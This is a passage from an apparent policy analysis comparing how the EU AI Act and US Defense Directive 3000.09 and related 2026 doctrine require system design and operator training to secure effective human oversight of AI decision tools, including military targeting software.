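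If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, the Omnibus lets it keep selling that model without meeting the new design rules. If the provider significantly changes the design, it has to comply in full. A company that sells recruitment software to private employers could therefore have a reason to leave a poor screen alone, if it feared that improving the screen would count as a significant change, and to write a new training course instead, which wouldn't carry that risk.

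Medical devices may get different treatment again. Where existing product law gives at least equal protection, the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the Act. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, and it may not reduce the overall level of protection. The range includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so the maker of a diagnostic program might have to follow only medical-device law when designing for oversight, while hospitals would still have to assign trained overseers under the AI Act.

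### Weapons and trained operators

The US Department of Defense regulates autonomy in weapons through Directive 3000.09. The directive is internal policy, so its duties fall on the department's officials, who have to pass design requirements on to contractors.

The original version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to give traceable feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off. The feedback requirement responds to Cummings's concern about systems that give their operators little information.

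The department's reference to "trained operators" made the standard for the display depend on the training. This is reasonable for specialists, since a display that an untrained visitor could understand might leave out what an expert needs. But it also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a failure. After the Patriot shootdowns, for example, a contractor could have argued that properly trained crews would have understood the display, while a trainer could have disagreed because no course would have made it clear.

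The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which replaced the earlier version, also requires both design and training. Designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The department must test each system realistically and establish training, doctrine and procedures for it. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum time for a decision, so officers could apply it to either ten seconds or ten minutes for a Patriot crew.

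The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that only recommends targets is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so it may fall outside the directive even if the directive covers the missile that hits those targets. Whether it does may depend on how closely the program is connected to the weapon. This gap matters for decision support because the artillery targeter's software could influence a strike as much as anything built into the missile.

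In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department met it. The White House wanted the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which concerns who may give orders, not how well they understand what a system shows them. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with external regulators. The organisation that buys the software and trains the users would therefore also judge whether it had done both properly.

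The military also revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026. Bloomberg reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV, that the doctrine describes a future move from systems in which people initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine predicts that AI will increase the tempo of operations and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so this does not contradict the doctrine's account of the future.

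If people only monitor actions that AI initiates, their position may resemble that of the Patriot crews, who had to object before the system acted. A faster tempo would also leave them less time to object, unless commanders used the time AI saves elsewhere for review. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, says the doctrine warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, but this warning does not give people time to check the output. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

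### What counts as proof?

The rules differ in what designers and trainers have to achieve:

| Rule | Who must act | What they must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers | A system that people can oversee effectively |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Measures that support AI literacy |
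| Directive 3000.09 | Department of Defense | "Sufficient confidence" in the weapon, through testing, training and procedures |

Article 14 looks the most demanding because it requires oversight to be effective, not just attempted. But it doesn't specify how to prove this. A good test would give typical users some wrong recommendations and count how many they reject. A provider could instead show that users know where the stop button is, but that is weak evidence that they would press it at the right moment. The technical standards may eventually require stronger evidence.

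Article 26 makes deployers responsible for their overseers' competence without requiring a particular test of it. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs include times, an office could use them to find officials who accept recommendations within three seconds. But the duty is to monitor the system, so an office could check that the software works without ever examining how its officials use it. Article 4 requires still less, since employers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

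Directive 3000.09 has the most explicit requirement for testing. A realistic test with an ordinary crew could expose a confusing display as well as a faulty sensor. But the directive requires "sufficient confidence" in the weapon system, which could perform as intended while its crew approved every target without thinking. In an earlier version, the Department of Defense (2017) said that testing and training "will ensure" the required performance. The newer wording is more accurate, because no test can rule out every failure, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

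### Psychological distance

These rules all deal mainly with whether users understand a system, rely on it too much or can control it. Article 14 aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but the abilities it requires of users concern the software. A screen that showed each claimant only as a number could support all of these abilities. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but this notice gives the official no information about the claimant.

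Article 4 comes closest to addressing distance. When employers plan training, they must consider the people on whom they will use the system. A benefits office could reasonably take this to mean that officials should learn what happens to a claimant who suddenly can't pay her rent, but it could also decide that the course need only mention discrimination.

The American directive's interface conditions concern the state of the weapon and its controls, not who is near the target. The revised targeting doctrine adds material on reducing harm to civilians. This could lead planners to find out more about who is in a building, but it would not necessarily make those people seem less remote to the planners.

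The evidence for humanising displays is too weak and mixed to justify a legal duty to show faces. A duty to display relevant facts that the organisation already has would be easier to defend and to enforce, because an inspector could not check whether an officer feels close to the people in a building but could check whether the screen shows that three people sleep there.
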